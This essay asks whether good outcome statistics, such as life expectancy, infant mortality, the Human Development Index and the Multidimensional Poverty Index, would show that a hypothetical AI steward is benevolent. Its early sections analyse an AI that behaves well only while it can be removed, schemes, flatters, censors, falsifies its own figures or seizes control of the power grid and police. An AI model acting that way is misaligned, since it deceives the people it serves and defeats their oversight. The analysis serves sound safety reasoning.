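# Outcome indicators as evidence that an AI steward serves humanity well

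## What good outcomes could prove about a steward

An AI steward is an AI system, or a set of them, with lasting authority over decisions that affect most people, such as how to run hospitals, what to tax and which crimes to pursue. No such system exists. If one did, the people living under it would probably judge it first by the statistics they already use for governments: life expectancy, child deaths, school attendance and the number of political prisoners. These are outcome indicators, measured quantities that people take as a sign of how well someone serves them. Good figures would be welcome in themselves, but it is less clear what they would prove about the steward.

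Most indicators are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something valued that nobody can measure directly. Years of schooling, for example, are a proxy for education. Other indicators, such as the number of children who die, are closer to what people care about, because each death matters in itself. The difference becomes important with an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on a given measure. An optimizer scored on years of schooling will keep children in school, but whether they learn anything depends on whether teaching them is the easiest way to keep them there.

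### Good service and benevolence

A steward serves people well if it produces good results for them, whatever the reason. It is benevolent if it has a stable disposition to serve people's interests for their own sake. A steward might serve people well because it is benevolent, because it would otherwise lose its authority, or by luck. A benevolent steward might also serve people badly because it is incompetent.

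Philosophers who write about trust have argued over a similar distinction between being reliable and being trustworthy. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people take your interests into their own because they have an interest in keeping up the relationship with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He meets Hardin's condition but is merely reliable, and the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Annette Baier's rival account requires goodwill, and she used it to explain why we can feel betrayed by a person but only disappointed by an alarm clock.

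Critics also object to basing trust on goodwill, since we trust strangers to be decent without supposing that they wish us well in particular. Karen Jones made an observation more relevant to a steward: we can expect someone to be reliably benevolent toward us and still not trust them, because values we do not share may shape their benevolence. A steward could sincerely want what is best for people and be wrong about what that is. Jones also came to worry that "goodwill" becomes a "meaningless catchall" if it stretches to cover every positive motive. The definition of benevolence above does not require warm feeling, but it excludes service that depends on what the steward gets out of it.

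A steward's motive affects how likely it is to keep serving people well when circumstances change. Motive therefore matters even on what Jones calls the "risk-assessment" view of trust, which holds that all that matters is how likely the other party is to do what you rely on them to do, whatever their motive. Suppose a steward serves people well in order to keep its position, which need only mean that it picks the actions that keep it there. It has reason to go on serving them for as long as they can remove it and good service is the easiest way to prevent that. It loses that reason if it gains control of the power grid and the police, so that people can no longer remove it, or if it finds that flattery or censorship would keep it in place more easily than providing medicine. A benevolent steward would have the same reason to serve people after either change as before.

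*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls a version of this the King Lear problem. Lear's two elder daughters were loving while he was deciding who would get the kingdom and contemptuous once they had it. People can't learn how a system would behave with power over them by watching it while they have power over it. There is no clean way to test this, because a capable system may be able to tell which situation it is in. A separate problem, which the paper names after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, concerns conduct in the present. Armstrong hid his doping so skilfully that he seemed unusually clean while winning the Tour de France seven times. Investigators did not conclude that he had doped throughout his career until more than five years after his last win.

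The same essay contains an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that fits a steward closely. An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it and to make the decisions a parent would make. The child has to choose using a work trial or interview of the child's own design. The applicants include "saints", who want to help, "sycophants", who want to please the child in the short run even if that harms the child in the long run, and "schemers", who want the money and power for themselves. All three types have reason to do well in the trial.

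One reply is that people would not need a steward to be benevolent if they could make sure its position always depended on how well it really served them, just as voters can get decent government out of ambitious politicians. The reasoning is sound, but its weakness is that this dependence must last. The steward's authority is lasting by definition, and people who rely on it for most things may find it hard to withdraw that authority.

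### Indicators that describe and indicators that decide

Life expectancy in a statistical yearbook describes how long people live. But if the steward would lose its authority under a charter when life expectancy falls, it has a reason to raise the figure by any means available, including means that do nothing for anyone's health.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated the general point in the 1970s as two "pessimistic laws". The more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, he argued, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt" whatever it was supposed to monitor. Writers now combine the two as Campbell's law, but the first concerns damage to the indicator itself, while the second concerns damage to the institution being monitored, such as a hospital or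 school.

Campbell used vote counts and census returns in Chicago to contrast figures used to make decisions with figures used only to describe. People there distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, even though the vote counts had far more safeguards. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always determined who got jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to corrupt the count, while until recently hardly any political decisions had depended on the census. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

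Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart coined the original at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that central banks in the early 1970s had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 might have explained some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once the authorities lean on it to control something. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway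 line" and based it on limited observation.

Part of the explanation is that people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also like to claim success, and so may overlook manipulation. The second observation is more worrying for a steward, because the steward may be both the party that has to meet the target and the authority that reports on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies several distinct ways in which pressure on a measure can spoil it.

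The popular wording of Goodhart's law claims too much. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that Goodhart was writing about proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system, and that plenty of measures survive as targets. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Anyone trying to eradicate smallpox does well to count smallpox cases. Davies advises targeting the thing you care about and avoiding things you only believe go along with it. For a steward's subjects, then, a true count of deaths should keep its meaning under pressure better than an index of "health system quality" would. This is only a partial defence, because Davies grants that people can game a system in other ways, and a count of deaths is no use if someone alters it.

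An AI system may also find the gap between a measure and its purpose faster than a human institution would. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test and change how the car ran during the test. That took people who understood the test and decided to cheat. But developers of AI models feed benchmark results back into training, so a model can adapt to the test without anyone designing the adaptation. There is now also direct evidence that frontier models can recognise when they are being evaluated.

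### The argument from good figures

The case for reading good figures as a sign of benevolence has five premises.

1. The indicators capture what serving people well consists in. If people value something that no indicator records, a steward could sacrifice it and still score well.
2. The results are due to the steward. Lives might have grown longer anyway, through medicine that was already on the way.
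3. The indicators keep their meaning when people judge the steward on them. This is the premise that Goodhart's and Campbell's laws threaten.
4. The reported figures are true.
5. Harm shows early enough to act on. A policy that raises incomes for thirty years and then ruins the water supply looks excellent for thirty years.

Therefore, the argument concludes, good figures are strong evidence that the steward is benevolent.

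The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each a 90% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give the whole set only 59%. The premises are unlikely to be independent, because a steward that ran the statistical office could use the same staff to falsify this year's figures and to hide the early signs of later harm.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the steward has served people well so far. To conclude that it is benevolent, we would also have to assume that a steward without benevolence would probably have done worse, and none of the five premises establishes this.

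### How much good figures weigh

The missing step is a comparison, and probability theory has a standard way of making it. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, states the rule as follows. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. To update a belief, multiply the odds held beforehand by that ratio:

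odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(figures | benevolent) ÷ P(figures | indifferent)

Suppose P(figures | benevolent), the probability of seeing good figures if the steward is benevolent, is 0.9. The rival hypothesis is that the steward is indifferent but wants to keep its position and knows that this depends on the figures. An indifferent steward would therefore try hard to get good figures, so suppose their probability is 0.8 under this hypothesis. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Someone who began 50% confident that the steward is benevolent, which is odds of 1 to 1, would end at odds of 1.125 to 1, or about 53%.

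Bad figures are half as likely under the benevolent steward (probability 0.1) as under the indifferent one (0.2), so seeing them lowers belief in benevolence from 50% to 33%. Bad figures change belief more than good ones do, because they are rarer and the two stewards differ proportionally more in how often they produce them.

The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio between the probability of good figures under a benevolent steward and their probability under a rival hypothesis. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give exactly as much support for benevolence as 0.09 and 0.08, so the 0.9 alone is not enough to confirm it. The ratio varies a great deal with the rival. In the table below, the benevolent steward has a probability of 0.9 throughout, and belief in benevolence starts at 50%.

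| Rival to the benevolent steward | Probability of good figures under the rival | Belief in benevolence after good figures |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | 0.1 | 90% |
| Indifferent, and its position does not depend on the figures | 0.3 | 75% |
| Indifferent, and its position depends on the figures | 0.8 | 53% |
| Writes its own figures | 0.99 | 48% |

Good figures are strong evidence against incompetence but weak evidence that a capable steward is benevolent. The two middle rows show a trade-off in making a steward's position depend on the indicators. Doing so gives an indifferent steward a reason to serve people, which may well be worth having, but it also makes the indicators a poorer guide to whether the steward is indifferent. In the last row, good figures count slightly against benevolence, because an honest steward occasionally has a bad year and reports it.

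These probabilities are all invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. Statisticians would call "the steward is indifferent" a composite hypothesis because it covers many different stewards, and the probability of good figures under it depends on how much weight one gives to each. Hawthorne notes that strict "likelihoodists" would refuse to use such a number at all, and that the classical school of statistics rejects this whole account of evidence. Even without exact values, if an indifferent steward would have produced the same figures about as often as a good one, the figures cannot do much to rule out indifference.

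Ten good years may be no better evidence of benevolence than one. Suppose that 90% of benevolent stewards and 80% of indifferent ones have the skill to keep the figures up and do so every year, while the rest fail from the start. The first good year rules out the stewards who lack the skill, and its ratio of 1.125 raises the probability that the steward is benevolent from 50% to 53%. Every later good year is then certain under both hypotheses, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 53%. Multiplying 1.125 by itself ten times would give a ratio of about 3.25 and raise the probability to 76%, but this is legitimate only if each year is a fresh trial in which an indifferent steward runs a new 20% risk of failure. That assumption is less natural for a capable system than the assumption that its skill persists.

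Reality would probably lie somewhere in between. If a benevolent steward has a 99% chance of following one good year with another, and an indifferent steward has a 98% chance, nine more good years bring the probability that the steward is benevolent to 55%.

More years of the same kind therefore add little evidence. A year in which the two stewards would be expected to act differently would add more. Suppose that serving people well one year required the steward to give up something it would otherwise keep, with no gain in security. If a benevolent steward had a 0.9 chance of doing so and an indifferent one had a 0.1 chance, seeing the steward serve people well that year would raise belief that it is benevolent from 50% to 90%. This test would be hard to arrange safely, because the steward would have to believe that its position no longer depended on pleasing anyone, and the simplest way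 to make it believe that is to make it true.

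## Mortality, longevity and healthy life years

Death rates have the best claim to come first among the figures people might use to judge a steward. Amartya Sen's *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998) sets out the case. People value being alive for its own sake, and they have to be alive to do anything else they value. Death rates also reflect conditions that can differ between countries with the same average income, including the diseases people are exposed to, health care, medical insurance, basic schooling, how orderly cities are and whether modern medical knowledge reaches villages.

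Sen's comparisons show that richer groups do not always live longer. Black Americans were many times richer than people in China or the Indian state of Kerala, but had a lower chance of reaching old age. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by more than six years in each of the two decades that contained a world war, and by between one and four years in the other decades from 1901 to 1960. Sen attributed the wartime gains to rationing, which shared food more evenly, and to wider public health care. Death rates can also reveal discrimination within a household that household income does not show. Where girls get less food and medicine than boys, more of them die.

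The British case is both encouraging and awkward for anyone judging a steward. The wartime governments fed people better, but they also censored newspapers and postponed elections, which life expectancy does not measure.

### How the figures are made

Life expectancy sounds like a forecast, but the usual figure, period life expectancy, summarises the death rates of a single year. Statisticians put an imaginary group of, say, 100,000 newborns through a life table. At each age they remove the share of people who died at that age in the real population that year:

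survivors to age x + 1 = survivors to age x × (1 − probability of dying at age x)

They then add up all the years the group lives and divide by 100,000. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines child mortality on the same principle, as the probability that a child would die before a given birthday "if subject to age-specific mortality rates of that period" (*Is globalization healthy*).

Life expectancy at birth is how long babies would live on average if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives, which never happens in practice. According to the WHO, world life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021, to 71.4, because of covid-19. Babies born in 2021 would lose that much only if the pandemic continued at the same level for the rest of their lives. The United Nations put the figure for 2024 at 73.3. Because life expectancy reflects only current death rates, it gives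 no early warning of delayed harm.

Infant deaths strongly affect life expectancy. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 75. Life expectancy is then 67.5 years. If a steward cuts the deaths to 10, it rises to 74.25, even though adults live no longer than before. Because life expectancy is an average, it also doesn't show how unequal lifespans are.

People may spend the added years of a longer life in poor health, so statisticians also calculate healthy life expectancy. If 70-year-olds have, on average, four-fifths of full health, each year lived at that age counts as 0.8 of a year. The WHO put global healthy life expectancy in 2021 at 61.9 years, 9.5 years below life expectancy.

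Two other measures combine death and illness. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure lost health. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* (Starodubov, Marczak and colleagues, 2018) calculates them by adding the years people lost by dying early to the years they lived with disability, weighted by severity. Someone who lives for 20 years with a condition weighted at 0.2 and then dies 15 years early loses 20 × 0.2 + 15 = 19 DALYs. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) measure health gained, on a scale where a year in full health is worth 1 and death 0. One way to value a year in poor health is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid the condition. Someone who considers eight healthy years as good as ten with the condition values each of the ten at 0.8.

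These weights are value judgements, and small changes in method can change them a lot. The Global Burden of Disease study, which produces most international DALY figures, asks members of the public which of two people, each briefly described, is healthier. Its 2010 edition gave complete hearing loss a weight of 0.033. For the 2013 edition, the researchers rewrote the description to mention trouble communicating and loneliness, and the weight rose more than sixfold, to 0.215, without any change in the lives of deaf people. Weights can also affect who gets help. If a steward maximising QALYs could save only one of two people of the same age, it would choose the one without a disability, because each further year of that person's life would score more.

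### Good governments, bad governments and death rates

Falling mortality is imperfect evidence that a steward rules well, because life expectancy has sometimes risen sharply under bad rulers. In China it rose by about twenty years under Mao Zedong, whose policies also caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) reports that Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016, though all four were among the least democratic third of countries. Governments can also be defended by such outcomes. When critics attacked the re-election of Rwanda's president with 98.7% of the vote, a former health minister replied that the true measure of democracy was "education, health, and security for the people".

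Bollyky and colleagues studied whether democracy affects how long adults live. They compared 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000, and stayed so, with "synthetic controls". Each control was a weighted average of lasting autocracies that matched the country on income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality. They excluded deaths from HIV because foreign donors had paid for HIV treatment under both kinds of government. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies than in their controls. For a 15-year-old who could otherwise expect to live another 55 years, that is about 20 months more.

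How much democracy explained depended on the cause of death. The researchers added up how democratic each country had been in every year since 1900, discounting earlier years slightly. This total explained 22% of the variation within countries in deaths from heart disease and strokes, compared with 12% for national income. It explained 18% for road deaths, compared with 7% for income, but only 4% for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. The researchers argue that donors paid autocrats to fight infectious disease and child mortality, and checked the results, while hardly anyone outside the country paid for blood pressure clinics. This may also be why at least four earlier studies found no link between democracy and child deaths. If so, death rates that rulers get no outside reward for lowering may be more revealing than the ones donors watch.

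Elections seemed to matter most. Removing free and fair elections from the measure of democracy left its link with deaths from these causes no longer statistically significant, while removing free expression or freedom of association made little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, since the heart disease result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052) and losing significance is a crude test of whether an effect has changed. The study is also observational, and many of its death rates are modelled estimates because poor countries often lack good records.

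Even if the finding is right, the proposed explanation is that voters can remove leaders who neglect public health, not that elected leaders are benevolent. Other factors cause most of the variation in heart disease deaths, so someone who knew only a country's death rates would often guess wrong about its government.

### Cuba's infant deaths

Cuba is the usual example of a repressive government with excellent health figures. Its official infant mortality rate fell from 38.7 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1970 to 4.0 in 2018, according to OnCuba News' *Why has infant mortality increased in Cuba*. But the revolutionary government inherited a good record. *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959* finds that Cuba had already reduced mortality faster than any other Latin American country with data, under governments that historians sometimes portray as corrupt and neglectful of the poor.

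Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017), in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, argue that Cuba's later infant mortality figures were too low. They compared Cuba with European countries that used similar definitions. A late fetal death occurs before birth, after 22 weeks of pregnancy or at a weight of at least 500 grams. An early neonatal death occurs in the first week of life. Infant mortality includes early neonatal deaths but not late fetal deaths, so an official who records a first-day death as a fetal death lowers the rate.

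| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2004 | Cuba | European average |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths (first year) | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Early neonatal deaths | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Late fetal deaths | nearly 13 | 4.2 |
| Late fetal and early neonatal together | about 15 | 6.6 |

Late fetal deaths and early neonatal deaths share many causes and usually rise and fall together. In Europe there were between one and about three late fetal deaths for every early neonatal death, while in Cuba there were more than six. Cuba's ratio was above four in every year from 1996 to 2012, so a coding error in one year cannot explain it. Gonzalez and Gilleskie's corrected estimate of Cuba's infant mortality is close to twice the official rate. They note that doctors under pressure to meet targets have a motive to misreport, but say their data cannot establish why the ratio is so high.

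Late abortions are one alternative explanation. Cuba's official definitions appear to exclude them from fetal deaths, but practice could differ. *Gestational Age Patterns of Fetal and Neonatal Mortality in Europe* gives a rough idea of their possible effect. Counting terminations as fetal deaths would have raised Italy's fetal death rate from 5.4 to 6.9 per 1,000, a large increase but much smaller than the gap between Cuba and Europe.

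Gonzalez and Gilleskie propose judging countries on fetal and infant deaths combined, so that reclassifying a death from one category to the other does not improve a country's results. People governed by an AI steward could use the same safeguard wherever two categories are easy to confuse, though it would not catch unrecorded deaths.

Doubling an infant mortality rate of 5.8 per 1,000 births would lower life expectancy by only about half a year, since each of the roughly six added deaths per 1,000 births removes some 78 years of life. *The virtues of repression* replies that Cuba's health indicators remain excellent by world standards even after the proposed corrections. In *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) attribute the results partly to repression. In a passage quoted by Econlib, they observe that Cuba spent 11.1% of its national income on health,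 and that a planned economy can put more into health care than people might want, leaving less for things they value more. Their point applies even if the figures are accurate. An AI steward could do the same with a much larger share of the economy.

Cuba's figures have since worsened sharply. EFE's *Cuba confirma una mortalidad infantil de 9,9 por mil* (2026) reports that infant mortality rose from 7.1 per 1,000 live births in 2024 to 9.9 in 2025, and Infobae's *La mortalidad de menores de cinco años aumentó en Cuba* (2026) reports that mortality before age five rose from 9.7 to 12.1. The government published both figures, which suggests that it was unable or unwilling to hide so large a deterioration. The Rio Times' *Cuba's Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026) reports competing explanations. The Pan American Health Organization points to power cuts and shortages of medical supplies,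 a Washington think tank blames American sanctions, and the Cuban health ministry blames the US embargo along with disease outbreaks, storms and unfilled posts. Public data do not show how much each factor contributed.

### The well-kept captive

A keeper could give a person good food, warmth and medical care, yet never let them leave. Zoos come close to testing how this kind of care affects survival in animals. In *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016) compared captive and wild populations of 59 mammal species. In 84% of the species, animals lived longer in zoos, which protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Short-lived species that breed fast and die in large numbers in the wild gained most. Long-lived species gained less, and a few did worse in zoos. Female elephants, which the researchers included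 only for visual comparison, lived longer in the wild.

Tidière and colleagues defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at age one had died. This measure excludes deaths in the first year, including those of young males that zoos cull. For long-lived species, the data also reflect how zoos kept animals decades ago.

None of this shows that people would live longer in captivity. The study did not include humans, who are a long-lived species, and many free people already have the food, shelter and medicine that a zoo provides. American prisons offer a closer comparison. In 2007 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics reported that the death rate of black state prisoners was less than half that of black Americans of similar age outside. The difference is mostly because their lives outside were dangerous and very sick people are less likely to be in prison, so it does not show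 that prison served those men well.

The zoo results show that a mammal can live longer without any say in how it lives. Every carnivore species in the study, for example, lived longer in zoos, yet carnivores are more prone than other animals to abnormal behaviour there. Tidière and colleagues ask whether zoo animals experience their enclosures as a loss of choice or as a safe home, and say that survival figures cannot provide an ethical verdict. Survival can also be a misleading measure of health. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* finds that penguins in zoos lived to a median age of about 21, against 13.5 in the wild, but chemical markers on their DNA suggested that they were ageing faster.

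As the elephant example suggests, bad captivity shortens life, so death rates can sometimes expose a bad keeper. But a zoo can build better enclosures and hire better vets. If its elephants then live as long as wild ones, death rates will no longer reveal a problem, even though the elephants are still captive.

### Forbidding risk and preventing births

A steward could also lengthen lives by forbidding people to do dangerous things. Some of this is ordinary good government. Bollyky and colleagues list enforcing laws on helmets, seat belts, drink-driving and speeding among the measures that reduce road deaths. But lawmakers usually weigh the lives saved against what people want to do, and an optimizer scored only on life expectancy would not.

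If a day's climbing carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and the climber has 40 years left to live, the day shortens her life expectancy by about three and a half hours. She may think the day is worth it, but an optimizer that gets no credit for her enjoyment will count only the lost time. It would ban climbing, then riding, then swimming in the sea, and it would have no reason to stop as long as it could remove another risk without creating a larger one. Healthy life expectancy would strengthen the case for the ban, because it also counts time spent injured.

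Preventing births is another way to reduce deaths. If a steward halved the number of births, about half as many infants would die, though each baby's chance of survival would be the same. Rates are therefore safer than counts, but they also fall if the steward prevents the riskiest births. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that more than 99% of pregnant women in Cuba had a scan of the fetal heart, and that many pregnancies with serious heart defects ended in abortion. Such abortions lower infant mortality equally whether the woman freely chooses or officials press her into it to protect a target, though pressing her does her a serious wrong.

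Life expectancy also does not measure population size. If a steward forced everyone to stop having children, life expectancy could keep rising until the last person died. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad for happy people never to exist, but people can object to the use of force without resolving that question.

Defenders of mortality as the first test can reply that survival is a precondition of almost every other good, since the dead cannot vote, learn, protest or climb. This supports a minimum standard of survival that every steward must meet, but it does not support making lives as long as possible. If years matter because of what people can do with them, a steward does not benefit people by adding two years to their lives while taking away most of what they would have done with the other eighty. Sen's first reason, that life is valuable in itself, does give some weight to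 the extra years, but few people live as though it outweighed everything else.

### What a rise or a fall would show

A rise in mortality under a steward would be a strong reason to investigate, starting with whether more people are really dying. *Unreported births and deaths, a severe obstacle for improved neonatal survival* describes a province where official records showed 4.2 newborn deaths per 1,000 births and a direct search found 16. If an honest steward took over that province and counted properly, newborn mortality would appear to quadruple. Small numbers can also mislead. EFE notes that an almost 9% rise in Cuba's maternal death rate in 2025 came from a single additional death. A real rise might come from an epidemic, a foreign embargo, or the steward lifting an unpopular ban on motorcycles. If none of these explains a large and lasting rise, the steward is probably failing people,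 whether through malice, indifference or incompetence.

A fall in mortality that passes the same checks would mean that people are living longer, which is good under any steward. It would also be evidence against gross incompetence and mass killing. But elected politicians, autocrats courting donors and zookeepers have all kept the people or animals in their care alive for longer, for quite different reasons. The fall would be stronger evidence of good stewardship if it came from fewer deaths from adult diseases that nobody rewarded the steward for treating, and if people were still free to take risks and have children.

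## Capability indices, averages and the worst-off

If long lives matter mainly because of what people can do with them, judging a steward requires finding out what people can do. The Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum built an account of welfare on this idea. In Sen's terms, a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as eating well, reading or taking part in politics. A functioning is what the person actually does or is.

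Sen's standard example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both eat almost nothing, and weighing them might show no difference. They have the same functioning but very different capabilities, because only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

In *Beyond Risk*, Fourie (2025) applies the capability approach to AI policy and summarises Sen's view as being that development is less about income than about expanding people's ability to live in ways they value. Nussbaum listed the capabilities that governments should put first, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, imagination and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and control over one's environment. Sen declined to fix a list because he thought each society should settle it by public debate. This disagreement would matter under an AI steward, since whoever writes the list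 decides what the steward has to provide.

Statisticians find functionings much easier to record than capabilities, because an unused opportunity produces nothing to record. They can sometimes infer a lack of capability from a bad outcome. Almost every parent wants their children to survive, so many child deaths are a good sign that parents lack the means to prevent them. Good outcomes are weaker evidence that people have capabilities. Someone who is well fed evidently had access to food, but may not have been free to refuse it. Fasting differs from starving because it is chosen, and a steward that force-fed hunger strikers would improve the nutrition figures by taking away that choice.

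### Building the Human Development Index

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI), the best-known index inspired by the capability approach. The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* (Fleurbaey and Ponthiere, 2022) connects the use of life expectancy in such indices to Sen's early complaint that national accounts ignored how long people live.

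UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) call each part of the index "a proxy for capabilities". They set a minimum and a maximum for each component and work out how far a country has got between them:

component index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The notes use Benin as an example.

| Component | Minimum | Maximum | Benin, 2023 | Component index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
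| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | 60.8 years | 0.628 |
| Schooling that children can expect | 0 years | 18 years | 10.4 years | 0.578 |
| Schooling that adults have had | 0 years | 15 years | 3.2 years | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The two schooling figures average 0.396. For income, UNDP takes logarithms before applying the formula, on the assumption that an extra dollar expands a poor person's capabilities more than a rich person's. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three results, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

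(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Iceland had the highest HDI in 2025, the latest year available, at 0.975, according to Exame's *Os países mais e menos desenvolvidos do mundo em 2026* (2026). Zachrisen's *Global utvikling i krabbegir* (2026) gives 0.973 for Norway in second place and 0.410 for South Sudan, the last of 193 countries. The world's HDI rose by only 0.001 that year, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) calls this the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years.

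Countries can reach the same score on the Human Development Index in different ways. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* gives both Brunei and Kazakhstan 0.837, though Brunei's income per person was more than twice Kazakhstan's and Kazakhstan's adults had, on average, three more years of schooling.

The HDI's maximums usefully limit an optimizer's incentives. An optimizer scored on life expectancy alone would always have a reason to forbid climbing, but one scored on the HDI would gain nothing from raising life expectancy above 85. It would also gain nothing from giving people friends, privacy or a say in how they live, because the HDI covers only a few of the items on Nussbaum's list and leaves out affiliation, practical reason and control over one's environment. Even for the items it covers, the HDI measures how long people live and study but not what else they could have done.

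### The price of a year of life

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its components, so a country could make up for a loss on one with an equal gain on another, however bad the first had become. Economists call this perfect substitutability. The HDI has since used the geometric mean. Suppose a steward scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on income and 0.3 on education. The arithmetic mean is 0.7, the same as for a steward that scores 0.7 on all three. The geometric mean is 0.62, because high scores on health and income no longer fully make up for a low score on education. The geometric mean is zero if any component is zero.

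The new formula had a side effect. Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, pointed out that any index combining income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. Ravallion, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, defines this price as the extra income that would keep the HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. With the formula above, it comes to approximately:

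price of a year = income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

The table applies this to three countries, using 2023 data and the current minimums and maximums. It also gives the price that an arithmetic mean would imply.

| Country | Income per person | Price of a year, arithmetic mean | Price of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | about $690 | $70 | $35 |
| Benin | $3,806 | $390 | $340 |
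| Kazakhstan | $30,989 | $3,160 | $3,270 |

Under either mean, a year of life has a far lower monetary value in a poor country than in a rich one, and the geometric mean widens the gap. Ravallion (2012) warned in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that most users would not notice this change. In the original 2010 version, Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum on the scale, so the country could have raised its HDI more by adding about half a dollar to each person's annual income than by adding a year to life expectancy.

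Ravallion also found that the value the index now implied for schooling was many times what schooling adds to people's earnings. In Benin, another year of schooling per adult would raise the HDI as much as about $1,170 of extra income per person. That is more than three times the income needed to match the effect of another year of life expectancy.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI by saying that these prices were irrelevant and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this was inconsistent with Rodríguez's own criticism of the old HDI for assuming constant trade-offs between components. Rodríguez's position has some merit while people use the HDI only to compare countries, since no government has to accept the price the index implies. But an optimizer scored on the HDI would act on that price. In South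 Sudan, it would choose a policy that added $40 to everyone's annual income over one that added a year to life expectancy.

A different formula may fix one fault and introduce another. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the HDI from a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices imply more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. The paper then constructs an index that avoids the assumptions behind both faults. But a formula that seems right for comparing countries may still be a bad guide to what a steward should do next.

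### Counting deprivations in a household

The HDI is built from national averages, so it cannot show whether the people with little schooling are also the ones who are ill. The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP publishes with a research centre at Oxford University, starts from households instead. Survey staff check each household for ten deprivations, and each deprivation has a weight. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives the tests:

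- **Health** (1/6 each): someone is undernourished, or a child has died in the past five years.
- **Education** (1/6 each): no member old enough to have done so has completed six years of school, or a child of school age is not attending.
- **Standard of living** (1/18 each): the household lacks clean cooking fuel, decent sanitation, safe drinking water nearby, electricity, adequate housing or basic possessions.

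A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to a third or more. A family that cooks with wood, has no electricity and keeps a daughter out of school scores 1/18 + 1/18 + 1/6, or 5/18, just short of the cut-off. If it also shares a toilet with the neighbours, it reaches 6/18 and everyone in it counts as poor.

The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by their average deprivation score. In Afghanistan, 64.9% of people were poor and their average score was 55.5%, according to Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* (2026), so the country's MPI was about 0.36. Across the 108 countries in the 2026 edition, 1.2 billion of 6.3 billion people were poor.

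Household-level data show which deprivations occur together. Suppose that in one country a tenth of households have both an undernourished member and a child out of school, while in another a tenth have only an undernourished member and a different tenth have only a child out of school. The two countries would have identical national averages for nutrition and attendance. But each affected household in the first country scores 1/3 and counts as poor, while each in the second scores 1/6 and does not.

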